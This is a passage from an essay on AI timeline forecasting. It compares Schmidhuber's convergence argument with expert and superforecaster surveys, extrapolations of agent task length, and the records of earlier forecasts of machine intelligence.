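| Tasks that take a person four to eight hours | 35 per cent in October, 13 per cent in March |
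| Monitoring training runs (August–October) | 79 per cent |
| Writing code that runs and serves models (August–October) | 25 per cent |

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may reflect that change as well as ability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company's view that humans are "still central" to AI development. The agents fail most half-day tasks in their makers' laboratories, so they don't yet match people across most mental work.

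*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks overstate the length of tasks that AI can handle with 80 per cent reliability. An estimate from benchmark trends gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September, 133 times the roughly 12 minutes that Naam derives from OpenAI's internal data. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, while real work is messier. He is probably right about the direction of the bias, but its size is uncertain, because researchers may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, and some of those jobs may be impossible. METR reports that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

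There are also signs of a feedback loop. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the speed-up. In Solomonoff's model, computing progresses twice as fast once machine researchers equal human ones. The two measures differ, but if METR's estimate is right, the mechanism he described in 1985 has begun to operate.

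### The trend authors against the experts

Most experts still expect machine intelligence later than the trend authors do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts made in April and May about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. The overall chance is therefore roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, had a median of 2047.

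Another of the panel's questions is closer to Schmidhuber's idea of convergence. It used the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave AI an 11 per cent chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave 8.5 per cent.

The experts' recent record weakens the case for deferring to them. Todd compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. The table combines some of Todd's cases with one from the Forecasting Research Institute.

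| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a major open mathematics problem by about 2054 | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
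| Experts, spring 2026: AI handles 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |

Todd's worst miss was in mathematics, where he gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. Because AI did solve one, his Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, is 0.93², or 0.86. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. Schmidhuber's forecast for 2040 can't be scored this way because he attached no probability to it.

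These misses don't automatically support the trend arguments. Solving a famous problem, earning revenue and replacing professionals are different achievements, and the experts may be wrong about the first two and right about the third. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now. But forecasters who underestimated the pace of progress on nearly everything measurable could well be underestimating it elsewhere.

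### Forecasts that need no deep history

The strongest competitors to the convergence argument are forecasts based on a few years of AI data. If the task length that AI handles with 80 per cent reliability keeps doubling every seven months from 3.1 hours in May 2026, it will reach 167 hours, a month of work, in September 2029, after 5.75 doublings over 40 months. Starting from Naam's 12 minutes in October 2026, the same calculation gives the middle of 2032, and Naam thinks the real figure is doubling more slowly than every seven months. Neither calculation uses data from before 2019.

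Dated forecasts of machine intelligence have done fairly well so far, with errors in both directions. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised that to about 75 per cent. The scenario was too cautious about revenue. It forecast $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.

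A little new data can greatly change a date forecast from a short trend. Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. After METR's estimate for Anthropic, he and the other forecasters in Lifland and colleagues all decided that one would probably arrive in 2027. Todd's forecasts were too slow partly because he assumed a rate between the older trend and the faster one since 2024, and the faster one turned out to be right. Someone who extends a short trend has to choose which few years to use, much as Schmidhuber had to choose which events to use.

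People who extend trends also predicted that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, thinks this is happening, partly because company founders told him about enormous profits on prediction markets. One said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months. These reports are suggestive, but founders whose systems lost money had less reason to tell him, so a public test on fixed questions would be better evidence.

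### What a hit would prove

If machine intelligence arrives by 2040, Schmidhuber's forecast will be correct, but so will those of several authors whose theories contradict his. Vinge and Moravec based their forecasts on hardware, and Solomonoff based his on a feedback loop among researchers. Modis already counts AI as a turning point on a curve that is about to fall. Korotayev's hyperbola ends in 2029, but he expects change to slow down around then. The arrival of AI therefore can't confirm both the theory that history converges and the theory that it slows.

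A correct forecast should count more against views that gave the outcome a lower probability. Suppose the chance of machine intelligence arriving between 2020 and 2040 was 60 per cent according to the convergence argument, 50 per cent according to a pure hardware forecast, and 15 per cent according to a typical expert in 2006. If it arrives in that period, the odds favouring the convergence argument over the expert's view rise fourfold. The odds favouring it over the hardware forecast rise only 1.2-fold, so a reader who started out thinking those two equally likely would end up favouring the convergence argument by about 55 to 45.

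The count should also include the failed dates. Henry Adams's phases ended in 1921, Panov's own fit converged in 2004, and the population formula of 1960 gave November 2026. Scoring only the surviving forecasts will make trend arguments seem to do well, because those forecasts haven't had time to fail.

The trend forecasters can reply that they publicly gave early dates when most experts thought such dates absurd. This is largely true. In 2006, the year of Schmidhuber's paper, a poll at a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research asked participants when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one per cent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent chose "never". Kurzweil had already published his 2029 date, and Moravec his hardware forecast.

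Trend forecasters in the 2000s deserve credit for recognizing that much faster computers would matter more than most of their colleagues believed. But AI has a long history of confident forecasts that set the date too early. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A reader in 2006 who trusted Schmidhuber over the Dartmouth majority would have been better prepared for 2026, but trusting Moravec, whose data began with mechanical calculators, would have prepared them just as well.
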